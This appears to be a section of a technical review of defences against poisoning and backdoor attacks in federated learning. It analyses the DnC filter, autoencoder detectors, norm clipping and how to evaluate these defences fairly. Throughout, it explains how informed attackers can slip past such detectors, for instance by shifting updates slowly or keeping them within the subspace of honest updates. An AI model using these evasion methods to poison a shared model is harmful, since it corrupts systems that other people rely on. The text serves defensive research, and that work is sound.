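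Even a bound of a small multiple of σ may permit serious damage if honest clients differ. If the honest mean has length 1 and σ is 2, a shift of 0.9σ can reverse the average's direction. *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data* (2020) distinguishes variation due to random batches from variation due to different data. A client can remove the batch variation by using all its examples in each step, but the variation due to different data remains. Lee and colleagues add that an attacker might succeed without moving the average much in any one round.

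The limit on attackers has to hold in every round. Li, Liu and colleagues say that deployed systems usually keep faulty and malicious clients below 1 per cent. At 1 per cent, a random selection of 100 clients would contain more than eight attackers about once in a million rounds. At 5 per cent, this would happen in about 6 per cent of rounds.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed a simpler filter in 2021, called divide-and-conquer or DnC:

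1. The server selects a random set of coordinates and subtracts the mean of the updates on them.
2. It scores each update by its squared projection onto the leading singular vector and sets aside the highest-scoring ones. The number depends on how many attackers it expects.
3. It may repeat this with other coordinates, and averages only the updates that it kept every time.

The proof uses the condition from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that the malicious and honest means differ by at least √(6/ε) σ, which is about 5.5σ when 20 per cent of clients are malicious. Some threshold on the projection then puts less than a share ε of each group on the wrong side. Attackers below this distance could move an unfiltered average by up to 0.2 × 5.5σ, or 1.1σ. The proof also assumes that the malicious updates have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, but attackers need not satisfy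 this. The basic filter's stability condition restricts only the honest updates.

When the data was IID and 20 per cent of clients were malicious, an attack tailored to DnC lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6.1 points, from 67.6 per cent. The strongest attack on the best earlier defence lowered accuracy by at least 30 points.

### What is proved for autoencoder detectors

PCA with a fixed threshold τ guarantees that the average of the accepted updates lies within τ of the subspace, because each update does, but it doesn't limit how far the average can move along the subspace. An autoencoder guarantees only that each accepted update lies within τ of the learned range. Their average may not, because the range can be curved. For example, the points (−1, 1) and (1, 1) lie on the curve (t, t²) and have zero error, but their average, (0, 1), lies off the curve. With Li and colleagues' batch-mean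 rule, attackers can also influence τ.

Conformal calibration can limit an autoencoder's false-alarm rate, but not how many attacks it misses. Bouman and Heskes prove that linear autoencoders can fail.

Li and colleagues prove nothing about how well their detector finds attackers. They claim that training converges as it would under FedAvg, because the detector only excludes some clients. They made a similar claim about reweighting clients in their 2019 system, on the grounds that it only reduces the learning rate. But excluding or reweighting clients can change where training converges. If two equally weighted clients have their lowest squared loss at 0 and 10, their average loss is lowest at 5. If the server rejects the second client every round, training will converge to 0 instead. Training can also converge even if an accepted client has planted a backdoor.

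### Adding other checks

Norm clipping shortens any change that exceeds a chosen length C. If attackers account for 30 per cent of the weighted average, they can move it by at most 2 × 0.3 × C from where it would be if they had sent honest changes, clipped in the same way. Clipping complements reconstruction error because it limits movement inside the subspace as well as outside it. The server has to clip the change since the last round rather than the full set of model weights, which is long even when the change is small. Li and colleagues point out that clipping does not stop sign-flipping. Small shifts can also still accumulate.

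Randomly choosing which coordinates to check makes it harder to hide a change in a few weights. Suppose an attacker alters the same 100 of a million weights every round, and the server examines 3,000. A fixed sample has a 74 per cent chance of containing none of the altered weights, and it would then miss them in every round. If the server draws a new sample each round, the chance of missing them in ten straight rounds is 5 per cent. Li and colleagues' VAE needs the same coordinates throughout, so the server would have to train several detectors on different samples and choose between them at random. Randomisation does not help against a change that stays within the linear subspace of honest updates, because the sampled part of that change still fits the pattern of the sampled honest updates.

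A second score helps most if it measures something different from the first. Two detectors that each miss 10 per cent of attacks would together miss 1 per cent if their errors were independent, but they are not independent if the attacker looks for an update that passes both. On CIFAR-10, *MagNet* combined one detector based on reconstruction error with two based on differences between probability distributions, and informed attackers still defeated it.

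Loss on clean data is a more useful addition because it measures harm, although it may not reveal a narrow backdoor. The server can also check the direction of updates. Li, Liu and colleagues first group updates by the angles between them and keep the larger group, which should exclude flipped updates if most clients are honest and their data are similar. They then compare the combined update with a running average of earlier ones. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5, the server halves the learning rate, and if it is zero or negative, the server discards the round. This protects against sudden changes, but a slow attack can gradually change the direction of the running average.

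### How to test the detector fairly

A fair evaluation starts by stating what the attackers know, how many clients they control and what they may send. The attackers should know everything about the detector, including its design, training data and threshold rule, except random draws that the server could realistically keep secret. The evaluators need to design attacks against this particular detector and report the worst result, not the average over standard attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that a defence that withstands fully informed attackers also withstands less informed ones, but the reverse does not hold.

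The results should include the shares of malicious and honest clients that the server rejects, the backdoor's success rate, and accuracy on ordinary data. Runs have to be long enough for small changes to accumulate. If the detector would be trained on client updates in practice, the test should include attackers during that training. Simpler methods should receive the same clean data, so the comparison shows what the autoencoder adds.

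How well the defence works can depend on whether attackers can see the honest clients' updates. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested DnC on non-IID handwriting data with 20 per cent of clients malicious. Attackers who could not see the honest updates lowered accuracy by at most 12.7 points, while those who could see them lowered it from 86.6 to 7.3 per cent.
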